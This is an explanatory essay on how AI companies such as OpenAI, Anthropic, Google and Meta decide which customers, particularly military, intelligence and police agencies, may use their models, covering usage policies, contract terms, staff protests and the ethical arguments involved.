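# Which customers AI companies accept and refuse, and why

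## What a customer restriction is and where it is written

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, restrict who can buy them and for what purposes. They exclude some countries, forbid some uses, and require certain buyers, especially armies, intelligence services and police forces, to apply before using the models. Seven American companies set such rules for widely used models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI.

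The most public dispute over these rules came in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the Pentagon) use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for developing autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use and, as TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* recounts, turned to more accommodating suppliers such as OpenAI. Anthropic had objected to two uses and lost the Pentagon as a customer, so refusing a use can have the same result as refusing a customer.

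### The kinds of rule

A customer-based restriction depends on the customer's type, location or owner, regardless of what the customer wants to do. For example, in its standard business contract, the Services Agreement, OpenAI forbids customers and their end users from using its services outside a list of supported countries, and bars anyone on US lists of sanctioned or export-restricted parties. A hospital in an unsupported country may not use the services, even if it only wants to shorten its discharge letters.

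A use-based restriction limits what people do with a model, regardless of who they are. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban "weapons development, procurement, or use", and the ban covers hobbyists and arms manufacturers alike. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a longer ban on the same subject and adds that its prohibitions do not categorically exclude any industry or line of business.

A rule is customer-based if the same use is allowed for one customer but prohibited for another, and use-based if the same customer is allowed one use but prohibited from another.

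Under prior approval, a company forbids a purpose unless it has reviewed and approved both the customer and the use. OpenAI has applied this rule to national security, intelligence and law enforcement since 20 November 2026. It considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's compliance commitments, and its approval covers only that partner, that use and those conditions. OpenAI had a somewhat similar rule for developers in general until late 2022, when it stopped requiring them to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead.

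Tailored government terms are contracts that loosen or alter the public usage policy for one government customer. Anthropic reserves the right to sign them where it judges that the contract's restrictions and safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. Tailored terms differ from prior approval, which the public rule already provides for, because they replace the public rule with one that outsiders may never read. The two can be combined, since OpenAI may attach written terms to an approval.

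Verified access gives vetted customers capabilities or looser safeguards that others do not get. It changes how the software behaves, but not necessarily what the contract permits. Anthropic uses filters to block some outputs in real time, and it tells users that a block does not by itself mean they broke a rule. Security researchers who test their own systems already comply with its usage policy, but Claude might still not help them until they are verified through the company's Cyber Verification Program.

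### The documents and which one prevails

Public argument is mostly about usage policies, which anyone can read. A company can change its usage policy alone, whereas changing a contract requires both sides to agree, as TechTarget points out. Usage policies change often. OpenAI announced its current version on 21 October 2026, and Anthropic's took effect on 12 November, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* on the tracking site ConductAtlas.

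A usage policy binds a business customer because the terms of service, which are also public, incorporate it. A customer that accepts Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* accepts the Usage Policy, the Supported Regions Policy and a set of product-specific terms. It agrees to answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who it is and what it is doing. The list of supported regions is a separate public document, so a company can exclude every customer in a country by removing that country from the list, without changing its main contract.

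Individual contracts can also contain restrictions, but they are usually confidential. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* partially describes one such contract and lists three uses that it rules out. OpenAI is the seller, and readers cannot check its description against the clauses it left out.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement sets out which of these documents applies when they conflict. The order form comes first, then the service-specific terms, then the agreement itself, and finally the policies. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) confirm that they override the agreement. The usage policy is the best known of these documents but ranks below all the others, so if a signed order form permits something the policy forbids, the order form applies.

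Under the same agreement, later policy changes do not apply to an order form that both sides have already signed, unless the law requires the change or the customer adopts a newer service. The October 2025 wording of OpenAI's *Usage policies* required approval for "national security or intelligence purposes" and did not mention law enforcement. A supplier of police software that signed an order on those terms in early 2026 could argue that the later approval rule for law enforcement does not bind it until renewal. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the current policy alone which customers it governs.

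Anthropic's commercial terms treat its documents as parts of one agreement, and Anthropic does not rank them. A serious conflict between them would go to an arbitrator. The parties also agree that neither counts as the drafter, so the customer loses the usual argument that unclear wording should count against whoever wrote it.

Governments get different terms. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US federal agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft, as of July 2025, the usage policy in force on an order's start date applies throughout that order, unless the agency buys more services or the law requires a change. If the agency considers a change material, the parties negotiate. If Anthropic drops a country from its supported list, the agency normally has six months to leave. These terms don't permit any additional uses, but they generally prevent Anthropic from tightening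 the rules alone during an order.

A large buyer can also require its own terms to take precedence over the vendor's. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, has issued a contract clause for language models that process government data. Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes it as a class deviation, a departure from the agency's regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October 2026.

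It is less clear how far that applies to use restrictions, because the clause is mainly about protecting data. GSA's March draft would have gone much further and licensed the government to use a contractor's AI system for any lawful purpose. GSA withdrew that in June and limited the licence to the purposes of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

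The last document is the model licence, which matters when a developer lets others download the model itself. An open-weight model has public parameters, the numbers that training produces, but its training code and data are not public. A developer can write the same prohibitions into a licence as into a usage policy, but once someone runs the model on their own machines, the developer cannot suspend their account or inspect their traffic. OpenAI faces a milder version of this problem with the software it lets customers install on their own systems. Its service terms require customers to delete every copy when the contract ends, but OpenAI depends on them to do it.

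### From developer to end user

There is often more than one customer, although all these documents refer to "the customer" in the singular. GSA's June draft, as described by Crowell & Moring, defined four roles in the supply of a language model: the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that configures it for a task, and the service provider that delivers the finished application. One company can fill several roles. GSA dropped the four definitions from the final clause, and contractors now pass the clause's duties down to subcontractors that handle government data. Operators, integrators and service providers can all be intermediaries, meaning firms through which an end user reaches the model.

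In Anthropic's commercial terms, "Customer" means whoever accepts the terms, and "Users" means that party's own customers and end users. In its usage policy, "users" means everyone who submits input, including through a cloud provider or reseller. A ministry that gets access through such an intermediary's customer is therefore subject to the usage policy without being Anthropic's customer, and may never have seen the policy.

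When a customer buys OpenAI's services through a reseller, the "order form" is the document that the customer and the reseller sign. Under OpenAI's contract, this form takes precedence if the contract documents conflict, even though OpenAI need not sign it. Presumably OpenAI's own contracts with resellers limit what resellers can promise. Since November 2026, OpenAI has also required prior approval for any firm that gives third parties direct access to its models, but not for firms that only build a model into an application.

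A developer can know less about what its model is used for when customers reach it through another company. Under its terms for customers who used Claude through Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) received data such as the volume of a customer's usage, but not the content. The customer had to make reasonable efforts to hold its own users to the policy.

### One request under each kind of rule

Suppose a defence contractor wants a model to translate the maintenance manuals of an armoured vehicle for the army that has bought it.

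A company that refuses all defence firms can reject the contractor's request to translate the manuals knowing only its line of business. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes such a rule. OpenAI does publish customer-based rules on countries and sanctions lists, but these would not exclude most contractors. An army that only receives the finished translation is not an "end user" in OpenAI's sense, because it never uses the model. But OpenAI also forbids use for the benefit of embargoed countries and listed parties, so someone has to know which army will receive the manuals.

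Under a use-based rule, the decision depends on the manual's text and not on who the contractor is, so a military museum that wanted the same text translated should get the same answer. Neither company lists translation itself as a forbidden use. Anthropic forbids customers to develop, produce, modify, design or test weapons, and to develop or operate software for firing and targeting them. A chapter on changing the gearbox is clearly outside that ban. A chapter on testing the gun's fire control after a repair comes closer to it, although the mechanic, not the translator, runs the test. OpenAI's shorter ban includes weapons "use", and a strict reader might count upkeep as part of use. To decide, the company has to see the manual or trust a description of it.

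Under a prior-approval rule, OpenAI would first have to decide whether translating manuals for an army is a national security purpose. It probably is, though a contractor could argue that the work is ordinary technical publishing. If OpenAI decides that it is, the contractor must wait while OpenAI examines the firm, the army, the task and the safeguards. The published rule gives OpenAI the decision but doesn't determine the outcome. It also works only if the contractor recognises that it has to ask.

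Even if the army has tailored government terms, they might not cover the contractor. Anthropic offers such terms to "governmental customers", and the contractor is a private firm. Unless the army's contract extends to its suppliers, the contractor's own account stays under the public policy, even for work that the army could lawfully do through its own account. Anthropic therefore needs to know which account the text comes from and which contract covers it.

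Verified access would be relevant only if a filter blocked part of the job. Even then, the programmes Anthropic names cover cybersecurity and the life sciences, and a chapter on ammunition falls under neither.

If the contractor used Anthropic's models through a cloud provider, on terms like those of 2024, Anthropic could still apply a rule about defence firms, because it can find out what sort of firm the contractor is. To apply a rule about chapters on guns, it would have to ask the contractor and trust the answer.

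### Where the kinds run together

OpenAI's rule against "law enforcement" purposes without approval names a use. But almost only police forces, prosecutors and the firms that supply them have such purposes, so the rule covers nearly the same customers as one that named them. The swapping test doesn't work here, because an unrelated customer, such as a florist, would not have the same use.

Anthropic's policy has the same feature, although the company describes it as a policy about use. It forbids analysing content to censor it on behalf of a government organisation, but it doesn't forbid content moderation. So it can allow a private platform to sort posts in a way that it forbids for a ministry. The policy also rules out "battlefield management", which only armed forces do.

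A rule is customer-based in effect if a company can apply it correctly by looking only at who is asking, however the rule is worded. The law enforcement rule nearly meets this test, but it falls short in routine cases. For example, a police department that wants help with its payroll has no law enforcement purpose, so the rule as written does not require approval. A reviewer who sees only the department's name on the account cannot tell what the help is for.

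## The reasons companies give for refusing or accepting a customer

Companies give four main arguments for their choice of customers. They say they refuse some customers to avoid sharing responsibility for what those customers do, or because the sale would be unlawful or dangerous. They say they accept others because those customers are accountable to courts and voters, or because democracies need capable AI. Revenue, staff protests, investors and governments also influence these decisions, and a company that gives in to pressure can usually justify its decision with one of the four arguments.

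### Complicity

The complicity argument has three premises:

1. The customer will predictably do serious wrong.
2. The supplier's product will help the customer do it.
3. Anyone who knowingly helps another to do wrong shares responsibility for it.

A supplier that accepts all three should refuse the sale. It need not want the wrong to happen, because foresight is enough.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI lab DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she no longer wanted to work for a company that was going to help kill people. She had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, so her objection applied to her employer's sales and not just to her own project.

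The strongest objection to refusing a customer is that it makes no difference if another supplier will step in. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* traces this defence of selling through British politics, including a remark attributed to the then Prince Charles that if Britain did not sell arms, someone else would. Christensen replies that a sale also does harm through what it expresses, and that this harm adds to whatever other sellers do rather than replacing it. This reply probably fits a public arms deal better than a software contract whose victims never hear of it. Anyone who defends refusing a secret contract has to show that the rival products are worse, or argue that taking part in a wrong is wrong even when it changes nothing.

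Suppliers of general-purpose software can also say that they do not know what the customer is doing. Turner (2026) rejects that excuse in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, which discusses Google's April 2026 agreement to supply its Gemini models for classified military work. Google cannot see how the Pentagon uses the models, and Turner argues that a company is still responsible if it agrees not to look. The excuse is also weaker when the supplier adapts its product to the customer. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, says that Google must remove technical safeguards that block a lawful government use.

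A lawsuit against Cisco, the American network equipment maker, also concerned adaptation. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, alleged that Cisco developed a surveillance system, the "Golden Shield", that helped Chinese officials identify, arrest and torture them. Cisco denies wrongdoing and says it does not customise products to facilitate repression, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*.

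In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ended the federal claims without deciding whether the allegations were true. It held that courts may not create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that foreigners had used to sue over abuses abroad. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover people who only aid a torturer. *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Scheffer, 2026) notes that victims can still try state and foreign courts. Scheffer, who had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, thinks the ruling frees American companies to equip repressive governments. American suppliers now face less risk of federal damages suits over abuses abroad, so complicity is mainly a moral argument for refusing a customer.

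### Accountability

States are allowed to use force and intrude on privacy in ways that private persons are not. Courts, legislatures and voters can correct a state that abuses those powers, and a software supplier has no mandate to do so. A supplier can therefore allow an accountable government more than it would allow other customers. OpenAI accepts this argument in its principles for national security work, which leave hard choices about force and privacy to governments that are accountable to their public and act within the rule of law.

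Courts and voters can only correct what they know about, and courts can only stop what the law forbids. Foreigners filmed by a drone also have no vote in the country that flies it. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team, doubts that a promise to stay within the law is much of a safeguard. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she recalls the Bush administration's memos on torture and the Obama administration's practice of leaving certain civilians out of its count of drone-strike casualties. Surveillance law has gaps too. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies may buy commercial data about Americans and analyse it with AI, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance.

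Critics usually reply that companies are even less accountable than governments. Shoker herself says democracy cannot survive on the goodwill of chief executives. On this view, weak oversight is a reason to improve oversight, and a company's veto is a poor substitute. But weak oversight can also be a reason for a company to wait before supplying a customer. OpenAI says it should not deploy powerful systems where no appropriate body can meaningfully oversee their use. A company that applies this principle has to check who inspects the particular agency and programme, because a country with free elections can still run a programme without outside inspection.

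### Security and legal duty

Companies also refuse customers because the law requires it. A company cannot legally sell to a buyer on a sanctions list, whatever it thinks of the buyer's plans, so such a refusal is not evidence of the company's values.

For security reasons, companies also refuse some customers the law would let them serve. A customer might train a rival model on the answers it receives, or pass its access to a hostile army. A company cannot tell in advance which customers will do this, so it refuses those whose country or owners it thinks pose the greatest risk.

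This is a crude way to sort customers, because it shuts out many harmless ones and a determined copier can still sign up through a company based elsewhere. Defenders reply that a supplier that discovers a forbidden use can suspend the account and stop further harm, but it cannot take back a capability that a rival has already copied. That justifies more caution about copying than about most kinds of misuse. But copying also costs the supplier sales, so the supplier has a commercial reason to refuse these customers as well as a security one, and outsiders have good reason to ask for evidence.

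### The duty to serve

Refusing a customer can also do harm. OpenAI argues that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves and to understand the technology well enough to govern it. It says authoritarian states will develop or obtain the technology anyway, and the balance of power could shift against democracies if they go without it. Turner says that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, gave a similar reason for abandoning the laboratory's commitment against weapons, which was that Google has to work with governments for democratic values to win out.

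Turner objects that the premises, even if all true, support selling to the Pentagon but not selling without conditions. A company could supply the uses it can defend and withhold the rest. To show how, he drafted 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules that would have allowed missile defence but ruled out autonomous targeting without human control. Officials, in turn, object to private companies having too much influence over critical government work, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). A customer that depends on a supplier's permission may also find the supply unreliable when it matters most.

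A company also cannot justify the same sale both by a duty to serve and by the excuse that someone else will sell. If another supplier would fill the gap, refusing would not leave a democracy undefended. By May 2026 Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar Pentagon terms, as Nolan reports, and only Anthropic had refused. The duty is therefore strongest for a company whose model is clearly better than the alternatives.

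Shoker points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was open to fully autonomous weapons in some cases but objected that current models were not reliable enough. Anthropic's objection was about the product, whoever the customer is, and it will no longer apply if the models become reliable.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a border agency rescues migrants at sea and deports some of them, and wants a model to sort reports of small boats. The duty to serve is strong here, because a faster search could save lives. Complicity depends on how the agency treats the people it finds. If it predictably deports them without a lawful hearing, the software that finds the boat contributes to that wrong as well as to the rescue. Courts offer less protection than usual, since a person who has already been deported will find it hard to sue. A use-based restriction would work if the agency ran rescue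 and deportation on separate systems. With a single system for both, the company has to accept or refuse the whole job, and in my judgement

 it should accept only if someone independent reviews deportations before they happen.

After federal officers shot two people dead in January 2026, Turner campaigned for Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies responsible, which are part of the US Department of Homeland Security. The department also handles disaster relief. Refusing only certain agencies spares that work, but a supplier can do this only if its contract allows it. Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel, the 2021 Project Nimbus, forbids them to deny service to particular government bodies, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

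Suppose an allied monarchy with no competitive elections wants a model to sort intelligence reports. The accountability argument does not support supplying it. Sanctions do not rule it out, though the supplier might worry about who else would get access. The complicity argument is serious if the reports cover the monarchy's own dissidents, because no independent court would stop it from arresting them. The duty to serve is an argument about democracies, but OpenAI extends it to partners whose access helps keep the global balance favourable to democratic governance. OpenAI also says that strategic alignment should not decide the question by itself. The monarchy would have a much better case if it wanted the model for missile warning, which protects its population and is hard to use against dissidents.

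### Reasons and pressures

A reason helps show whether a sale is right, while a pressure influences the company regardless. For example, voters' ability to remove a government is a reason to trust it as a customer, but the government's ability to ruin the company is a pressure to accept it.

Revenue is the most obvious pressure. Google had already won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and deployed Gemini to three million Pentagon personnel before its classified deal, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Investor pressure is harder to identify because shareholders who want growth want much the same thing as sales staff.

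Governments can also punish a refusal. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that when Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, the administration cancelled its contracts and designated it a supply chain risk, a label the administration had previously applied only to foreign companies. Turner warned colleagues that Google was also vulnerable because of its government contracts and antitrust cases. A company that signs because it fears such treatment may be acting prudently, but that fear is not evidence that the customer deserves trust.

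Employees who threaten to leave in protest put pressure on management, but they often do so because they accept the complicity argument. Shoker thinks companies keep their military policies vague to preserve "optionality", which lets executives respond to any of these pressures without openly breaking a rule.

### Project Maven

Google's best-known refusal followed a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google won a contract for the programme in September 2017. According to The Intercept (2018), the military wanted help with images from its 1,100 drones to better target strikes on the Islamic State. Google worked through a contractor, ECS Federal, and its role stayed hidden until journalists revealed it in March 2018. Executives described the contract as worth only $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million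 a year.

More than 4,000 employees signed a letter demanding that Google cancel its AI drone contract with the Pentagon and stay out of "the business of war", and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff on 1 June 2018 that Google would finish the 18-month contract in March 2019 and not renew it.

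Google conceded less than its staff had demanded. It did not cancel the contract early or rule out other military work, and Greene's division was still pursuing a much larger Pentagon cloud contract. Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. According to Turner, these principles led the company to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract. But in March 2019, The Intercept (2019) reported that Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, appeared to hedge in an email on a complete break with Maven. Amazon and Microsoft later took over the drone work.

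Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. The complicity argument had not become stronger or weaker since 2018, but the market for military AI had grown and Google's staff had lost influence. Hassabis's argument about democratic values could justify the change, though pressure would explain the timing at least as well.

### Staff protests in 2026

In February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter supporting Anthropic's position and asking both companies to refuse two uses, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous lethal targeting. The Maven protesters had wanted Google to stop all military work. More than 160 Google employees and more than 40 OpenAI employees signed the letter on its first day, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 people had signed by 10 March. Google's parent company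 employed nearly 200,000 people and OpenAI fewer than 10,000.

OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon within hours after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned in protest, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Staff and customers objected at the same time, so it is hard to tell which group influenced him.

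More than 30 employees of OpenAI and DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuits against the government.

On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees sent a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject a classified military AI deal, as AFP reported in *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signatories, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, argued that Google could not monitor its models on isolated classified networks. Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, and management told staff that Google "proudly" works with the US military.

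Google still refused some military work. The Next Web reports that in February it left a $100 million drone swarm contest after an internal ethics review. Google was apparently willing to sell general access to its models but not to build a particular weapon, although it cannot check whether the Pentagon keeps to that distinction on a classified network.

The protests continued after the deal. In May, DeepMind's British staff began a campaign for union recognition (Nolan 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). A Google director resigned in June, according to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins 2026), and Turner left as well. Dean had left by August but did not publicly link his departure to the Pentagon.

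A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that staff now have less influence because layoffs have weakened their bargaining position and because, after 2018, Google closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that they had used to organise. Many employees did not know about the classified deal because Google never announced it internally.

Even so, the 2018 protest affected Google's sales eight years later. Some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, according to New York Times reporting that Turner quotes. Some officials became more concerned because Google employees signed the brief for Anthropic, and some in the administration worried that the company might pull out again.

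## Military and intelligence customers

At the start of January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. By the end of July 2025, the Pentagon had awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Meta had opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and arms makers. OpenAI had deleted its ban, Anthropic had kept its bans but negotiated exceptions, Meta had exempted a class of customers, and Google had withdrawn the promise it made after employees protested against Project Maven.

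### From bans to negotiated access

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version banned customers from using the service to harm themselves or others, gave "develop or use weapons" as the example, and dropped the words "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) made it public. OpenAI's changelog entry for that day mentions only a clearer text with more guidance for particular services.

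OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first said the company wanted universal principles that ordinary users could remember. In a second email he added that it also wanted to pursue national security work that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI told Army Technology that it had been unclear whether the old word "military" ruled out such projects. That was a fair reason to amend the policy, but if OpenAI had only wanted to help secure open-source software, it could have written an exception instead of removing the whole category.

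Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the narrower wording allowed support for military operations as long as nobody was strictly developing a weapon. She thought the distinction was disingenuous because command and control systems are part of the weapon. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written about the risks of military use with OpenAI researchers, objected that the new text put legality ahead of safety, and much of warfare is lawful. Her objection became stronger two years later, when the Pentagon was asking every supplier for "all lawful uses".

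It is harder to tell how much the old ban prevented. In 2023, OpenAI declined to say whether it would enforce the ban, and custom chatbots on its platform suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. The first government projects OpenAI described after the change were also low-stakes. They included the DARPA work, research with Los Alamos National Laboratory and administrative help for the US Agency for International Development.

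Anthropic's usage policy of June 2024 prohibited weapons work and "battlefield management applications", but let the company agree different terms with certain governments. Anthropic's *Expanding Access to Claude for Government* announced exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies". These agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking or expose sabotage campaigns. They could also use it for early warning of military activity, which Anthropic justified by saying that a warning gives diplomats time to prevent an attack. The bans on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations still applied. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be.

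Anthropic's work for defence and intelligence agencies expanded in November 2024, when it agreed to supply them through Palantir, a data analytics contractor, with Amazon as host. Officials would use Claude to review documents, find patterns in data and help make decisions, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that handle classified information, in June 2025 and expected the agencies to use it for operational support and strategic planning as well as intelligence analysis.

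Anthropic's later explanation was also broader. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI was of existential importance for defending democracies and defeating "our autocratic adversaries". He pointed out that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks. Anthropic later lost the Pentagon as a customer over two uses it refused to allow.

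Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama, its family of open-weight models, prohibited military and warfare applications. In November 2024 Meta made an exception. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Llama was available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to the private firms that support them. He named 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Scale AI was adapting it for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities.

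This exception depended on the customer. An American contractor could use Llama to plan an attack, while a Brazilian air force engineer was still banned from using it to summarize the same maintenance documents. Clegg did not list any uses that remained off limits for the exempted customers. He wrote that countries using AI for national security are responsible for doing so ethically and in line with international law.

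Clegg argued that an open-source standard for AI would emerge whether or not the United States took part, and that an American standard would be better for democracies than a Chinese one. That is a reason to want many developers to build on Llama, but it hardly depends on the US Army being one of them. A stronger argument, which Clegg did not make, is that a hostile army can download the model and ignore the licence's ban on military use, so the ban mainly held back armies that Meta had less reason to fear.

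Google's 2018 principles ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm; weapons and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury"; surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"; and technology whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Google deleted all four prohibitions on 4 February 2025. In *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions* (2025), published by Senator Markey's office, three US senators asked the company for an explanation and complained that its blog post about the revision did not mention the deletion.

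Google's *Responsible AI* justified the change on the grounds that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had published frameworks companies could rely on, and that democracies should lead in a global competition for AI. Google replaced the four exclusions with a promise to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Human Rights Watch (2025) objected that Google had given up explicit prohibitions without explaining how its products would "align with" human rights.

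Google's old pledge, made in 2018, ruled out less than people commonly believed. A general-purpose language model does not have injury as its principal purpose, so Google could have argued that the pledge allowed it to sell Gemini to an army. Google's cloud division said at the time that it would keep working with the government on cybersecurity. The company stayed further from military work than its principles required, because the Maven revolt had made it wary of any defence project, according to Fortune (2026).

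In the 2025 post, Google also said it would consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or relied on widely available technology. This distinction helps explain why, in 2026, it sold the Pentagon access to its standard models but pulled out of a contest to build drone swarms.

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to AI companies of up to $200 million each. The office wanted the companies to build "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, and said the partnerships would also teach the companies what national security customers need (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI had accepted its award in June, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Signs $200M Defense Department Deal, Then Calms Fears About Weaponized AI*. xAI announced its contract and offered its products to government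 buyers at the same time, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

Military staff could also use commercial models without these contracts. CDAO was already providing many of the latest ones through an Army workspace run with the firm Ask Sage, and through data platforms including Maven Smart System, which grew out of the programme Google had left.

### Anthropic's public policy and its exceptions

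Under Anthropic's policy of November 2026, an army may use Claude for payroll, medical training or spare parts on the same terms as any business, but not for weapons. The 2024 version of the weapons rules covered producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing weapons. The current version also covers software that operates weapons, including software for targeting and fire control, and prohibits mounting weapons on drones. Anthropic tightened this wording for the general public while its work for the US military expanded.

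Some general bans also affect military customers. Anthropic forbids exploiting a computer system without its owner's authorisation, which rules out most offensive cyber operations. It also forbids creating misleading information about groups or events, which rules out much military deception. Neither ban has an exception for acts a government has lawfully ordered.

Anthropic lists "battlefield management" in the section on surveillance, as an example of tracking people without their consent, but does not define it. The ban could cover only software that follows people around a battlefield, which would allow a program that sends fuel trucks to the right brigade. It could also cover everything commanders use to direct their forces. A military customer would have to ask which reading applies.

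The same section is a bigger problem for intelligence services because it forbids monitoring a person's communications or associations without consent, even by analysing data that someone has already collected. Most spying involves this kind of monitoring. An agency that kept to the public policy could use Claude to study foreign newspapers or organise its budget, but not to work out who a suspected saboteur had been phoning. The clause on tailored government terms therefore matters most to intelligence customers.

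The wording of that clause has not changed since June 2024. It lets Anthropic adjust the restrictions to fit a government customer's public mission and legal authorities if Anthropic considers the remaining safeguards adequate. The clause doesn't limit which governments can qualify or which prohibitions Anthropic can relax, and Anthropic does not have to publish the adjusted restrictions.

There is a good case for a clause that lets Anthropic exempt some government agencies from its usage bans. A ban on tracking people that is strict enough to stop stalkers would also stop a counter-terrorism unit that has a warrant and an inspector general. The weak point is that Anthropic alone decides which safeguards are adequate. In 2024 it disclosed which kinds of work it had exempted and which bans remained, and it could do so again for later contracts without naming an agency or revealing an operation.

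### OpenAI's Principles for National Security Partnerships

OpenAI handles the same problem with prior approval. The criteria are in its Principles for National Security Partnerships, which it published on 8 July 2026 and added to its usage policy that autumn. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that staff from several departments helped write the principles and that David Kris, a national security expert, gave independent advice. OpenAI wanted to be open about its approach because it was expanding its work on cyber and biological defence with the United States and its allies.

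**Eligibility.** OpenAI first reviews the customer. It gives priority to the United States, its home jurisdiction, and then to key allies and partners. It also considers democratic governance, individual rights, the quality of oversight and the risks of the particular deployment, so an alliance is not enough by itself. Eligibility is "only a threshold for engagement", so OpenAI can still turn down an eligible government's request because of the intended use. If a partner's conduct persistently departs from the principles, OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end the partnership.

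This order is sensible. A company that looked only at the use would have to treat a request for border surveillance from Norway the same way as one from a military junta, and it would have no grounds for refusing Norway anything if it looked only at the customer.

**Excluded uses.** OpenAI excludes four kinds of use for every partner:

- mass domestic surveillance;
- high-stakes decisions about identifiable people without appropriate human judgement, such as an automated finding that someone meets the legal standard for arrest;
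- the use of force without appropriate human judgement;
- evading the law or oversight, which includes helping with war crimes or getting round elections and audits.

OpenAI does not list offensive operations among its limits. It argues that the same capability can be offensive or defensive depending on its purpose and context.

**Human judgement over force.** People must make informed decisions about the conditions in which a system operates, including the type of target, how long and where it may act, and what constraints apply, but they do not have to approve each action. OpenAI does not exclude targeting as such, but it gives closer scrutiny to systems that automate substantial parts of it. It considers how close the software is to the use of force and whether people can manage it effectively.

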